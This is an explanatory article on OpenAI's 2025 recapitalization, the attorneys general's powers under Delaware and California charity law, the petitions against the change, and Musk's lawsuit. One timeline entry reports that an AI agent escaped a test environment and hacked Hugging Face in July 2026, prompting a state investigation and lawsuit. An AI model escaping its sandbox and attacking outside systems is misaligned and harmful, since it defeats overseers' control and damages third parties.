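# The Delaware and California attorneys general and OpenAI's 2025 recapitalization

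## OpenAI's structure and what the 2025 recapitalization changed

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity incorporated in Delaware. Since 2019 it has done most of its work through a for-profit business under that charity. In October 2025 it replaced the business's unusual ownership terms with ordinary stock. This was a recapitalization, in which a company's owners exchange one kind of claim on it for another. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, are their states' chief law officers and supervise charities there. Both investigated OpenAI's plans for more than a year. On 28 October 2025 they announced that they would not oppose the change, after OpenAI had made commitments about the charity's control of the business, about safety decisions and about advance notice of later changes.

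An attorney general who thinks a charity is misusing its property can sue. A non-objection means that the attorney general has decided, on the facts then known, not to. It is neither a license for the company nor a court's approval. Bonta told Fortune that his office would "not be in court opposing OpenAI's recapitalization plan", but he attached conditions. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with the charity, his promise not to object holds only if OpenAI omitted no material facts from what it told his office.

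Opinions on the result differ. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the company had made several changes because of the talks and that the public was better off for them. In Castanet's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, Robert Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, called the charity's control of the business "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the charity had ever imposed its values on the business.

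### The charity of 2015

OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit renamed OpenAI Foundation in October 2025, was incorporated in Delaware on 8 December 2015. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which registered the nonprofit as a charity in California, includes its certificate of incorporation and bylaws. The corporation has no stock, so it has no owners. Its directors run it, and under those bylaws the sitting directors elect the board each year. Its purpose was to fund "research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence" for the public's benefit, and not for anyone's private gain.

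A charity in this sense is an organization legally bound to a public purpose. Under the certificate, the nonprofit's property is "irrevocably dedicated" to that purpose. No director or other private person may profit from it, and if the nonprofit closes, whatever remains after its debts must go to another charity or to a government. Anything the nonprofit owns on these terms, including cash, software or a stake in a business, is a charitable asset. The nonprofit may sell such an asset, but the proceeds remain dedicated to the same purpose. Because a charity has no owners to challenge directors who depart from its purpose, Delaware law makes the attorney general the representative of its beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice noted in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) that OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity".

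That phrase comes from the mission as OpenAI reworded it around 2019: to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

In its first years, the nonprofit had no product or commercial revenue and relied on donations. According to OpenAI's *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* (2024), donors gave $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from co-founder Elon Musk. Amazon, Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud also contributed computing credits and discounts.

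### The capped-profit company of 2019

In 2019 OpenAI estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion, many times what it had raised. In *OpenAI LP* (2019), it announced a company that could take investors' money under the nonprofit's control. Most of the staff moved into the company. In its 2020 filing with California, OpenAI reported that the nonprofit had contributed "tangible and intangible assets" to it. According to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025), a letter from its lawyers to Bonta, the nonprofit received in exchange a stake equal to the fair market value of those assets, based on an independent valuation. It also kept a residual claim. The lawyers maintain that these two interests have been the nonprofit's principal charitable assets ever since.

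The nonprofit's residual claim came from a cap on investors' returns. OpenAI set the cap for first-round investors at 100 times the money they put in, and everything above it belonged to the nonprofit. An investor who put in $10 million, the figure TechCrunch used when the company was new, could therefore receive up to $1 billion. If the investment earned $600 million, the investor would keep it all. If it earned $1.5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get $500 million. With a cap of five times, the investor would keep $50 million of that $1.5 billion and the nonprofit would get $1.45 billion. Ordinary stock has no cap, so the investor would keep the full $1.5 billion.

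It is hard to estimate how much the nonprofit stood to gain, because OpenAI never published the later caps. Fortune (2019) reported that later investors would get different caps and that Microsoft, which invested $1 billion that year, was not in the first round. A forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, says OpenAI negotiated the later caps with each investor and quotes chief executive Sam Altman as saying in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now". If he was right, the claim on excess profits was worth much more than the 100-times cap suggests.

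Besides accepting a cap on their returns, investors signed agreements that put the mission first, even if they lost their entire stake. The company had no duty to make a profit. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial interest in the business, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

### Why investors wanted ordinary stock

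The structure remained in place through the launch of ChatGPT in 2022 and more than $13 billion of investment by Microsoft. The Decoder noted that Microsoft reportedly had a claim to roughly 49% of the profits. In November 2023, the nonprofit's board used its power to dismiss Altman. Nearly all the employees backed him, and he returned within days. Castanet dates the effort to restructure from that episode.

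OpenAI said it needed to change its structure to raise money. In December 2024 it wrote that investors at the scale it now needed wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". Unlike ordinary shares, which are easy to price, a stake in OpenAI had capped returns and came with a warning that the mission might make it worthless. In their letter to Bonta, the lawyers wrote that many potential investors had turned OpenAI down because of the structure, and that those who did invest had made their money conditional on changing it. They also noted that Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI in 2025 and Google $75 billion, and argued that a charity that falls behind such companies has little influence on how AGI turns out.

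Engadget's *OpenAI's new for-profit plan leaves many unanswered questions* pointed out that OpenAI had raised $6.6 billion only two months before it declared the old structure inadequate. But the terms of that round support OpenAI's case, because the $6.6 billion would turn into debt if OpenAI did not become a for-profit business within two years. Investors were putting real pressure on OpenAI to offer ordinary stock, but that does not by itself explain why the nonprofit should also give up control.

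### The first plan and the final structure

Under the plan that OpenAI published on 27 December 2024, the business would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit, in this case OpenAI's mission. Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to balance that benefit against the stockholders' financial interests and the interests of the people affected by the company's conduct. The corporation would "run and control" the business. The nonprofit would exchange its interest for shares at a price set by independent advisers and hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI argued that this would make the nonprofit one of the best-resourced in history.

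Under this plan, the nonprofit would have survived but lost control of its subsidiary, which would have changed form. Reports at the time often loosely called this a conversion of the nonprofit into a for-profit. On 5 May 2025, after talks with both attorneys general and with civic leaders, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The revised plan, described in *Evolving OpenAI's structure* (OpenAI, 2025), kept the public benefit corporation and the ordinary stock. In a letter to employees on the same page, Altman wrote that capped profits had made sense when it looked as if one AGI effort might dominate, but no longer did with many companies in the field.

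The table compares the three arrangements. The figures for the nonprofit's earlier and proposed stakes come from *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the change. The campaign took them from press reports. "The PBC" is OpenAI Group PBC, the public benefit corporation that has run the business since October 2025.

| | Capped-profit structure, 2019 to October 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Structure of 28 October 2025 |
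|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints directors | The nonprofit's board controlled the business and elected its own members | The PBC's stockholders; the nonprofit would have only the votes that came with its shares | The nonprofit alone appoints the PBC's directors, through special shares called Class N stock |
| Who owns what share | Nonprofit: about 2%, plus all profits above the caps. Microsoft: reportedly about 49% of profits | Nonprofit: no published figure; reports of about $30 billion, or 9–19% | Nonprofit: 26%, plus a warrant. Microsoft: roughly 27%. Employees and other investors: 47% |
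| What happens to the caps | 100 times for the first investors, negotiated for later ones; the excess goes to the nonprofit | No mention of the caps; ordinary shares for all | No caps; every holder's stock gains value in proportion |
| Where safety decisions sit | With the nonprofit's board and, from 2024, its Safety and Security Committee | No separate provision; the PBC would run the business | With the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release |

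OpenAI's *Our structure* lists the closing shares and values the nonprofit's 26% at about $130 billion, which implies about $500 billion for the whole PBC. The warrant gives the nonprofit additional stock if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, but OpenAI has not disclosed how much. People disagree about whether the stake and the warrant were a fair price for the claim on profits above the caps.

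The recapitalization left the nonprofit with far more control than the December 2024 plan would have, but less than it had before. The 2019 documents put the mission ahead of profit in everything the business did. The PBC's directors must weigh the two, and they may let returns prevail on matters such as pricing or lobbying. The attorneys general obtained an exception for safety and security, where the directors may consider only the mission. Not For Private Gain called the result a "substantial improvement" on the first plan but still "inherently contrary" to the charitable mission. OpenAI stresses that the nonprofit can replace the PBC's directors at any time. But most of those directors also sit on the nonprofit's board, so much of the value of that power depends on their willingness to replace themselves.

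### Timeline, October 2024 to November 2026

- October 2024: OpenAI raises $6.6 billion on terms that require a change of structure within two years.
- 9 October 2024: Jennings opens Delaware's review.
- 27 December 2024: OpenAI publishes its first plan.
- 9 April 2025: More than 50 California organizations petition Bonta to halt the plan, as the San Francisco Foundation announced in *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*.
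- 17 April 2025: Not For Private Gain writes to both attorneys general.
- 5 May 2025: OpenAI announces that the nonprofit will keep control.
- 12 May 2025: Not For Private Gain writes to them again about the revised plan.
- 15 May 2025: OpenAI's lawyers answer the April petition.
- September 2025: Bonta and Jennings write to OpenAI about child safety.
- September 2025: OpenAI announces that the nonprofit's stake will exceed $100 billion and that it has a non-binding memorandum with Microsoft.
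- 23 September 2025: Bonta says that a talk with Altman "encouraged" him, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025).
- 10 and 13 October 2025: OpenAI gives California notice of the recapitalization.
- 27 October 2025: Bonta's office and the nonprofit enter into the California memorandum.
- 28 October 2025: Jennings announces Delaware's Statement of No Objection, Bonta confirms that he will not oppose the change, and OpenAI completes the recapitalization.
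- 6 May 2026: The coalition EyesOnOpenAI asks Bonta to revisit the agreement, in a letter that the Economic Security Project publicized in *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026).
- 21 July 2026: OpenAI discloses that an AI agent escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, as the Associated Press recounted in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).
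- Early September 2026: News emerges that Bonta is investigating the attack, in a Politico report relayed by Shopifreaks in *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face* (2026).
- 16 November 2026: Bonta sues OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court, as CBS News reported in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

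## The legal powers of the Delaware and California attorneys general

OpenAI's nonprofit answers to two states because it is incorporated in Delaware and operates and holds assets in California. State attorneys general supervise charities under a doctrine called *parens patriae*, which Brody, a scholar of charity law, traces to the English view of the sovereign as father of the country. The attorneys general protect a charity's property and purpose, while the Internal Revenue Service decides whether it keeps its tax exemption.

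Jennings and Bonta could investigate the recapitalization, and if they found a breach of duty, they could ask a judge to block or undo it. Their leverage in negotiations with OpenAI therefore depended on the likely outcome of such a lawsuit.

### Delaware: the representative of the beneficiaries

Jennings's authority comes mainly from common law, the law made by judges' decisions. Outsiders do not share that authority, as a case about the industrialist Howard Hughes shows. Hughes founded a medical research institute and died in 1976 without naming a successor to run it. The administrator of his estate joined Delaware's attorney general in a lawsuit over who should control the institute. In *Wier v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (1979), the court held that the administrator had no right to take part, because the attorney general has the "exclusive power" to sue to enforce a charitable trust.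 Citing a treatise on trusts, the court reasoned that a charity's beneficiaries are a large and shifting part of the public, that usually none of them can prove they in particular will benefit, and that charities would face constant litigation if any of them could sue. This reasoning fits OpenAI better than almost any other charity, because its beneficiaries are all of humanity.

The leading case on how the attorney general may use this power concerns the F.M. Kirby Foundation, a charity. In 1985 its four directors, all siblings, approved a swap of the foundation's 1.1 million shares in the Alleghany Corporation for about 2.1 million shares in American Express. One of them chaired Alleghany, and all four owned large blocks of its stock, so they had a motive to favor Alleghany over the charity. Delaware's attorney general, Charles Oberly, challenged the swap as unfair to the foundation.

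Walsh, writing for the Delaware Supreme Court in *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), said that a charity's beneficiaries, like a company's stockholders, can challenge a deal in which the directors have a personal interest, but that the attorney general must act for them. Oberly, the attorney general, wanted the court to apply trust law, which all but forbids trustees to deal with themselves. Walsh refused, reasoning that a founder who chooses a corporation over a trust also chooses the more flexible rules of corporate law. Under those rules, a conflicted deal can stand if a neutral body, such as a committee of independent directors or a court, finds it fair.

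Charity directors have a duty that other directors lack. Walsh wrote that because a charity exists for a limited purpose, its directors have a "special duty" to further that purpose and look after its property. A court will not second-guess their ordinary judgments, but they have no legal power to take an action that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to the charity's goals.

This special duty was Jennings's best argument against OpenAI's December 2024 plan, under which the nonprofit would have given up control of the business that carried out its mission. The fairness test applied to both plans, because each would have the nonprofit trade its claim on future profits for stock. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, Jennings wanted the nonprofit to keep control and to be treated fairly, both financially and in its access to OpenAI's technology.

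Oberly lost his case. Alleghany's bankers had asked for a discount on the foundation's shares, the foundation's lawyer had asked for a premium, and they settled on the market price. The trial judge found that the foundation had received more than it would have from the available alternatives, and the Supreme Court agreed. A judge would have found OpenAI's exchange much harder to check because no market set a price for the nonprofit's claim on profits above the caps.

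### California: the Supervision Act

Bonta's powers rest largely on statute. California's Supervision Act governs the oversight of charities and the people who hold property for them. Section 12598 of the California Government Code, which is part of the act, gives the attorney general "primary responsibility" for supervising charitable trusts and for protecting the assets of trusts and public benefit corporations. In California, a public benefit corporation is a kind of nonprofit, unlike the PBC that OpenAI formed in Delaware, which is a business with stockholders.

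California can have authority over a charity chartered in Delaware. In the California memorandum, Attorney General Bonta cited sections 12582.1 and 12588 for his authority over "foreign" (out-of-state) nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California. In May 2025, OpenAI's lawyers had left open how far that authority extended. In October, the nonprofit agreed in the memorandum that it "operates and holds charitable assets in California", which would make it hard for the nonprofit to argue that Bonta had no jurisdiction.

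The California attorney general can investigate a charity before filing a lawsuit. Government Code section 12588 allows him to examine a charity's transactions and relationships to find out whether it is carrying out its purposes. He can require the charity and any agent, beneficiary or "other person" to testify under oath and produce records. Section 12584 also allows him to collect whatever information he needs for the state's register of charities, which OpenAI joined in 2017. A private plaintiff usually has to file a lawsuit, and survive the first attempts to have it dismissed, before obtaining comparable evidence.

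Section 5913 of California's Corporations Code requires a nonprofit public benefit corporation to notify the attorney general at least 20 days before it disposes of all or substantially all of its assets outside its usual activities. This gives the office time to sue, but the charity does not need the office's consent. Nonprofits that run health facilities face stricter rules, which OpenAI's lawyers said did not apply to it. Title 11, section 328, of the state's regulations sets out how to give notice. The memorandum applies that section to certain later changes at OpenAI, and under its terms a notice that omits material facts does not count as filed. These rules mattered little for the recapitalization itself, because OpenAI gave its formal notice only on 10 and 13 October 2025, more than a year into the investigation.

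If the attorney general finds a breach, he can go to court under section 12591 to secure compliance. Section 12596 gives him ten years from the time the claim arises to sue to enforce a charitable trust, place property under such a trust, or recover property and its proceeds. Section 5250 of the California Corporations Code, *Examination By Attorney General* (2007), allows him to examine a corporation at any time and sue to correct a departure from its purposes. Sections 5250 and 5913 are in the part of the code written for California's own nonprofits, so OpenAI could have disputed whether they bind a Delaware charity.

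The lawyers' letter of May 2025 suggests how OpenAI would have defended itself against Bonta. The petitioners had relied on older California cases in which, according to OpenAI, telemarketers raised money under false pretenses or charities handed property to their own members. OpenAI replied that it had done nothing similar, because the nonprofit had received fair value in 2019 and had never diverted its stake from charitable purposes. That is a good answer to an accusation that someone took the nonprofit's property, but it does not settle whether a charity may give up control of its main work even at a fair price. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn the plan that raised this question.

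### What would have followed an objection

In Delaware, an objection to the recapitalization would have led to a lawsuit with roughly these steps:

1. Jennings sues the nonprofit and its directors in the Court of Chancery, where judges decide disputes about Delaware corporations without a jury. If the deal has not closed, she asks for an injunction. To get one before trial, she must show that she will probably win, that delay would cause irreparable harm, and that this harm outweighs the harm to OpenAI.
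2. The judge decides whether the directors had a conflict of interest. Walsh found a conflict even in the two Kirby directors who had stayed away from Alleghany's vote, because they sat on both boards and voted for the charity. Jennings could have made the same point about Altman, who ran OpenAI's business and sat on the nonprofit's board, and about directors who were due to join the PBC's board.
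3. If independent directors approved the deal, the judge largely defers to them. Jennings then has to prove that it threatens the charity's purpose or endangers its assets. OpenAI would have relied on this rule, since its lawyers described the nonprofit's board as majority independent.
4. If no independent body approved the deal, the burden shifts to the directors. They must prove its "entire fairness", which covers both the price and the way they negotiated.
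5. If they fail, the judge can rescind the deal or, where that is impractical, order them to compensate the charity. A judge can also remove a disloyal director. The losing side may appeal to the Delaware Supreme Court.

Bonta would have sued in a California superior court, the state's ordinary trial court, on behalf of the people of California. He could have asked for an injunction against the exchange or, once it had closed, for the return of assets. As the plaintiff, he would normally have had to prove his case. He would also have faced an early dispute about whether California or Delaware law set the standard for the directors' conduct.

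A lawsuit could have hurt OpenAI even if OpenAI won, because its investors had given it only until October 2026 to change its structure. The Kirby siblings' dispute spent nearly five years in court, from August 1986 to June 1991, though Chancery can move much faster when a deal is pending. The risk of delay gave both offices strong leverage in negotiations.

The attorneys general also had reasons to avoid a trial. If they lost, OpenAI could complete the exchange without making any commitments, and even a win might not have produced the reforms they wanted. Oberly had asked for enough outside directors on the Kirby board to end the family's control. Walsh thought this was inconsistent with Oberly's accusations, because it would have left supposedly unfaithful directors in office. Jennings and Bonta got a milder reform of this kind by agreement. Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's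 directors would not sit on the PBC's board.

### Where the two states' powers overlap and could conflict

Courts generally follow the internal affairs doctrine, under which the law of the state that chartered a corporation governs the duties of its directors. For OpenAI that means Delaware law, wherever a lawsuit takes place. The Californian petitioners argued that the doctrine did not apply. OpenAI's lawyers chose not to argue the point, and wrote that such questions were "not profitably addressed" while the company was cooperating with both attorneys general.

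In the memorandum, Bonta agreed that Delaware law defines the duties of loyalty and care that the nonprofit's directors owe. OpenAI's promise to keep its headquarters in California is subject to those duties and to the board's ability to advance the mission. If the directors concluded in good faith that the mission required a move, Bonta would receive advance notice but would have no clear right to forbid it.

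Under this division, Delaware law determines whether the directors acted properly, while California law determines what Bonta may investigate and which actions he may bring to protect charitable assets in his state. Both offices could still challenge the same exchange. If Jennings had accepted the recapitalization and Bonta had sued, OpenAI could have argued that she had already represented every beneficiary, including Californians. Bonta could have cited section 12591, which bars courts from modifying or ending a charitable trust unless California's attorney general is a party. OpenAI could have replied that its nonprofit is a corporation, not a trust. No judge had to choose between these arguments because the two offices coordinated their reviews and reached the same decision.

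Both offices have direct power over the charity but can reach the business only through the charity's rights over it, a further limit that worried critics. Not For Private Gain argued in May 2025 that this indirect route was effective under the old structure because the capped-profit company had taken on by contract the nonprofit's duty to put the mission first, so the attorneys general could enforce the mission throughout the business. A PBC's directors do not by default have to put the mission first, so an attorney general who wanted to keep that priority had to get it written into the new documents before the exchange, while a lawsuit was still a credible threat.

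### What a non-objection means in law

A non-objection was the natural outcome because each office was deciding only whether to sue. The phrase is common in Delaware charity cases. In Wright's *In the Matter of The Stephen A. Marks Foundation, Inc.* (2026), for example, a founder's widow asked the Court of Chancery to confirm her as the sole director of his charity from an earlier date. Jennings's office told the court that it did not object to her becoming a director but did object to the date. Wright, a magistrate, then examined the statute independently and recommended denying the petition, whereas no judge reviewed OpenAI's recapitalization.

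Jennings's decision not to challenge the exchange of October 2025 may make it harder for her to undo it later. Walsh wrote in the Kirby case that an attorney general who does not challenge a conflicted transaction "would effectively ratify it on behalf of the beneficiaries", and OpenAI would quote that sentence if Jennings tried to undo the exchange. The quotation would help OpenAI much less if she sued over something the directors did afterwards, or over facts that OpenAI had kept from her.

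Oberly's own lawyers had complained that this rule leaves beneficiaries dependent on the "inclination and budget" of a public official. Walsh answered that Delaware law gives the attorney general this task, and that even a ban on conflicted deals would need someone to enforce it. The complaint still has force, because a charity as large as OpenAI can outspend the office that supervises it. Jennings partly addressed this problem by hiring outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis & Company as financial adviser. By contrast, the Kirby foundation's directors had approved their swap without a banker's opinion, and Oberly had asked the court to order one.

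Bonta's promise not to object also assumed that the exchange was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. It required the nonprofit's board to approve the exchange, and it required that no material change in OpenAI's business make its information out of date. If one of these conditions failed, Bonta could argue that the promise no longer bound him. He also reserved all his rights, and both sides agreed that the memorandum would not determine their rights in other litigation. The promise therefore protected OpenAI from an immediate challenge to this exchange but did not excuse its later conduct.

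### Why the attorneys general mattered more than private plaintiffs

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a competitor, xAI, tried to stop the change himself. In *Musk v. Altman*, which he filed in federal court in California in August 2024, he accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of betraying the charity to which he had given $38 million. Because he could not sue on behalf of the public, he relied on his own donations, which he said had created a charitable trust. OpenAI disputed this claim.

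Jennings told the federal court in late December 2024 that she was reviewing OpenAI's plans, Business Standard reported. Her statement came in an amicus brief, a filing by someone who is not a party to the case. Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025) noted that the judge was considering Musk's request to halt the change while the case went on. Musk's side welcomed the investigation but said Delaware had come too late and could not protect his interests, according to *Musk Says Delaware's Sudden Interest In OpenAI Comes Too Late* (Mealey's, 2025). The judge accepted Jennings's brief. A forum post, *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied*, records that the judge later rejected a brief from former OpenAI employees because it made factual assertions and did not help with the legal issues.

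Musk also asked Bonta for relator status, which allows a private person to sue in the state's name with the attorney general's permission. That status would have removed the doubt about his right to sue for the charity. Bonta's office refused Musk and his fellow applicant, Shivon Zilis, in a decision served on 14 April 2025. OpenAI's lawyers gave the decision to the federal court the next day in a *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). The office wrote that Musk had not shown how the lawsuit would benefit the public and that he seemed to want OpenAI's charitable assets for his own purposes, according to Fidelity's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Two months earlier, a group led by Musk had offered about $97 billion for control of OpenAI. Musk's lawyer replied that the office had misunderstood the bid and that Musk did not want to buy OpenAI if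 its nonprofit structure stayed as it was.

After the attorneys general decided not to object, Musk and OpenAI argued about how that affected his lawsuit. Musk's lead lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said that the attorneys general "cannot sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct", as Bloomberg Law reported in *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). OpenAI told the court that Musk was trying to "usurp" the two states' authority, according to Swift's *OpenAI says Musk seeks to usurp states' authority over for-profit transition* (2025). Toberoff was right that two officials' decision not to sue does not decide a private claim, and the case did go to trial. But OpenAI's point has support in the Hughes case, where Marvel thought it better for one public authority to decide when to enforce a charity's purpose. In April 2026, OpenAI asked both offices to investigate Musk for "improper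 and anti-competitive behavior", as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026).

The trial lasted three weeks and ended on 18 May 2026 without a ruling on whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. According to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring a charitable-trust claim. OpenAI said this period had run out because his direct donations ended in 2017 and the for-profit company dated from 2019. Musk said the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, as AP reported in *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon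 Musk* (2026). OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt called the outcome "substantive", saying it showed that Musk had held back his claims to use them against a competitor. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo stressed that there was no finding on the charitable trust and said he would appeal.

Musk lost because he sued too late, but Bonta would still have been in time because he has ten years to sue. If the breach took place in 2019, as OpenAI's account of the timing implied, California could sue over it until 2029. It could sue over the recapitalization itself until October 2035, although Bonta would first have to show that his promise not to object no longer applied. Musk had asked for damages payable to OpenAI's charitable arm and for Altman's removal from the board, remedies much like those an attorney general could seek. But he had to prove his right to sue, meet a shorter deadline and answer the charge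 that he was acting for a rival company. Jennings and Bonta faced none of these obstacles, and they could negotiate with OpenAI before the recapitalization.

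## The petitions to the attorneys general and the withdrawal of the first plan

Public Citizen first wrote to Bonta about OpenAI's charitable status on 9 January 2024, seven weeks after the nonprofit's board had dismissed Altman and taken him back. By October 2025, charities, labor unions, law professors, former employees and a competitor had also asked one or both attorneys general to act. Some wanted the nonprofit to keep control of the business, while others thought the nonprofit had already failed and wanted independent charities to take over its assets.

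### How the two reviews began

Jennings opened Delaware's review on 9 October 2024, before OpenAI had published a plan. Reuters had reported in September that the company intended to move control of its main business from the nonprofit to a public benefit corporation. Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* (2024) quoted an October letter in which Jennings told OpenAI's lawyers that her office needed to review the terms before any deal closed. She wrote that the charity's beneficiaries had an interest in ensuring its assets did not pass to private owners "without due consideration". Taylor responded that the nonprofit would continue to exist under any restructuring and would receive full value for its stake, but he made no promise about control.

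California's earliest publicly dated formal step came on 6 December 2024, when Christopher Lamerdin, a deputy attorney general, wrote to OpenAI, according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI's Conversion To a For-Profit Company*. He reminded OpenAI that its articles irrevocably dedicated its assets to its charitable purpose. He asked it to provide, by 8 January, its restructuring plan, the value of the assets and an explanation of how it meant to transfer them. Informal talks with Bonta's office had begun by early November, according to two unnamed people cited in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI in Regulator Talks to Become For-Profit Company* (2024). The office may therefore have opened its investigation before Lamerdin wrote.

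OpenAI still proposed to end the nonprofit's control when it published its plan later that month, so the inquiries alone had not persuaded it to drop the idea.

### Requests to move the charity's assets elsewhere

Public Citizen wrote to Bonta four times in 2024, and to both attorneys general on 17 December 2024 and 12 September 2025. Weissman argued that the business had taken over the nonprofit in November 2023, when it in effect removed the board that had tried to fire its chief executive. He said the nonprofit had become a "rubber stamp" and wanted the attorneys general to dissolve it and give its assets, including its control of the business, to independent charities.

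California had a precedent for paying independent charities. In the 1990s, the health insurer Blue Cross of California moved assets into a for-profit subsidiary and then, according to The Markup, gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations. In its September 2024 letter, Public Citizen raised the question of a control premium, the extra amount buyers pay for the power to run a company. When it first wrote to both offices, Public Citizen also said that the nonprofit could not bargain independently with a business that dominated it, and pointed to Altman's conflicting roles.

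Weissman thought the revised plan of May 2025 might be worse than the old arrangement. In Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, he argued that the nonprofit would control the business and probably own its largest block of stock. The business would then answer to almost nobody except a board that he believed it already dominated. If the attorneys general accepted the plan anyway, he wanted the payment for the lost profit caps to go to new charities.

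As evidence, Weissman cited OpenAI's lobbying for federal rules that would override state regulation of AI, although Altman had told the Senate in 2023 that regulation was essential. He also cited reports that OpenAI would invest in Merge Labs, a brain-interface company Altman was co-founding, though Weissman acknowledged the details were murky. These examples make OpenAI look like an ordinary technology company, but they are weaker evidence about the nonprofit's board. Directors who sincerely believed the mission required OpenAI to stay ahead of its competitors might have approved the same lobbying.

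EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of nonprofits, unions and foundations, made a similar demand in a 29-page petition to Bonta on 9 April 2025. The signatories included the heads of the San Francisco Foundation, the California Endowment and United Ways of California, and the director of the Teamsters' California public affairs council. Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025) reported that the coalition had about 60 members and described the petition as a formal step that would require Bonta to respond.

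The main argument in the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) is about charitable trusts. Under the California cases it cites, a charity that accepts property holds it in trust for the charity's declared purpose, as if the donor had expressly limited its use. The petitioners argued that this trust covered OpenAI's early research, software and staff as well as its cash. They alleged that OpenAI had breached it, or was about to, in four ways:

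- In 2019, the nonprofit moved its staff, research and computing resources into the capped-profit company without reporting the transfer to the attorney general under section 5913.
- In November 2023, people with a financial stake in the business overturned the board's dismissal of Altman, which showed that the board could no longer protect the assets.
- OpenAI removed from its certificate a promise to seek to open-source its technology (publish it for others to use), but continued to use assets it had acquired under the old wording.
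- In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control over the business.

The petitioners also argued that the profits promised to investors violated OpenAI's federal tax exemption. On jurisdiction, they accepted that Delaware law governs matters such as bylaws and board meetings, but said California had the closer connection to the assets because the nonprofit had built them up there.

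The coalition asked Bonta for a forensic accounting and then a lawsuit to halt the restructuring. It wanted the court to establish the full value of the assets, including the nonprofit's right of control, and to transfer all of them to charities independent of OpenAI.

The petitioners conceded that the 2019 structure was "technically acceptable" because the nonprofit's board controlled the capped-profit company. This weakens their claim that the board had lost control before the December 2024 plan, because the claim then depends heavily on the events of November 2023, which can be read in two ways. The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman and used it. But nearly all the employees backed him, and without them the board would have had little left to control.

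### Requests to keep the nonprofit in control

The Not For Private Gain campaign wanted to keep the nonprofit in charge and strengthen its board. Its first letter to both attorneys general was dated 17 April 2025. Ten former OpenAI employees signed it, including Page Hedley, who had worked there in 2017 and 2018. Law professors such as Lawrence Lessig and Lucian Bebchuk also signed, as did three Nobel laureates: the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton.

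Not For Private Gain (2025) argued that building AGI is only one means to OpenAI's mission. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing and start helping if another safety-conscious project comes close to AGI first. The campaign applied the rule from the Kirby case that a charity's directors may not threaten its purpose. It argued that no amount of money could buy back the influence that comes with controlling a leading AI developer. The signatories compared the plan to a nuclear-safety charity selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good causes.

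This argument counts against any settlement in which OpenAI pays charities in exchange for control. It is weaker against Weissman's preferred remedy, because he wanted another charity to take over the controlling interest as well as the money.

The campaign also warned Jennings and Bonta that they would lose power themselves. Under the first plan, only stockholders could sue the PBC's directors over how they weighed profit against the mission, and stockholders have financial reasons to favor profit.

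OpenAI responded, in an Associated Press report carried by MarketBeat, that its business would have the same legal form as Anthropic and xAI, except that OpenAI would also keep a nonprofit arm. The letter's signatories had already addressed this comparison, writing that OpenAI's competitors are not charities with a duty to the public and that OpenAI had accepted some competitive disadvantage when it chose its structure. They acknowledged that a strong competitive position might help the mission indirectly, but thought OpenAI had not shown that this benefit outweighed the loss of control.

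The signatories admitted that the existing safeguards had not stopped management from trying to remove them, so they asked for more than a halt to the plan. They asked the attorneys general to investigate 13 questions and to remove any director who had undermined the integrity of the board's decision. They also wanted most directors to have no financial interest in the business and the board to have its own staff and budget.

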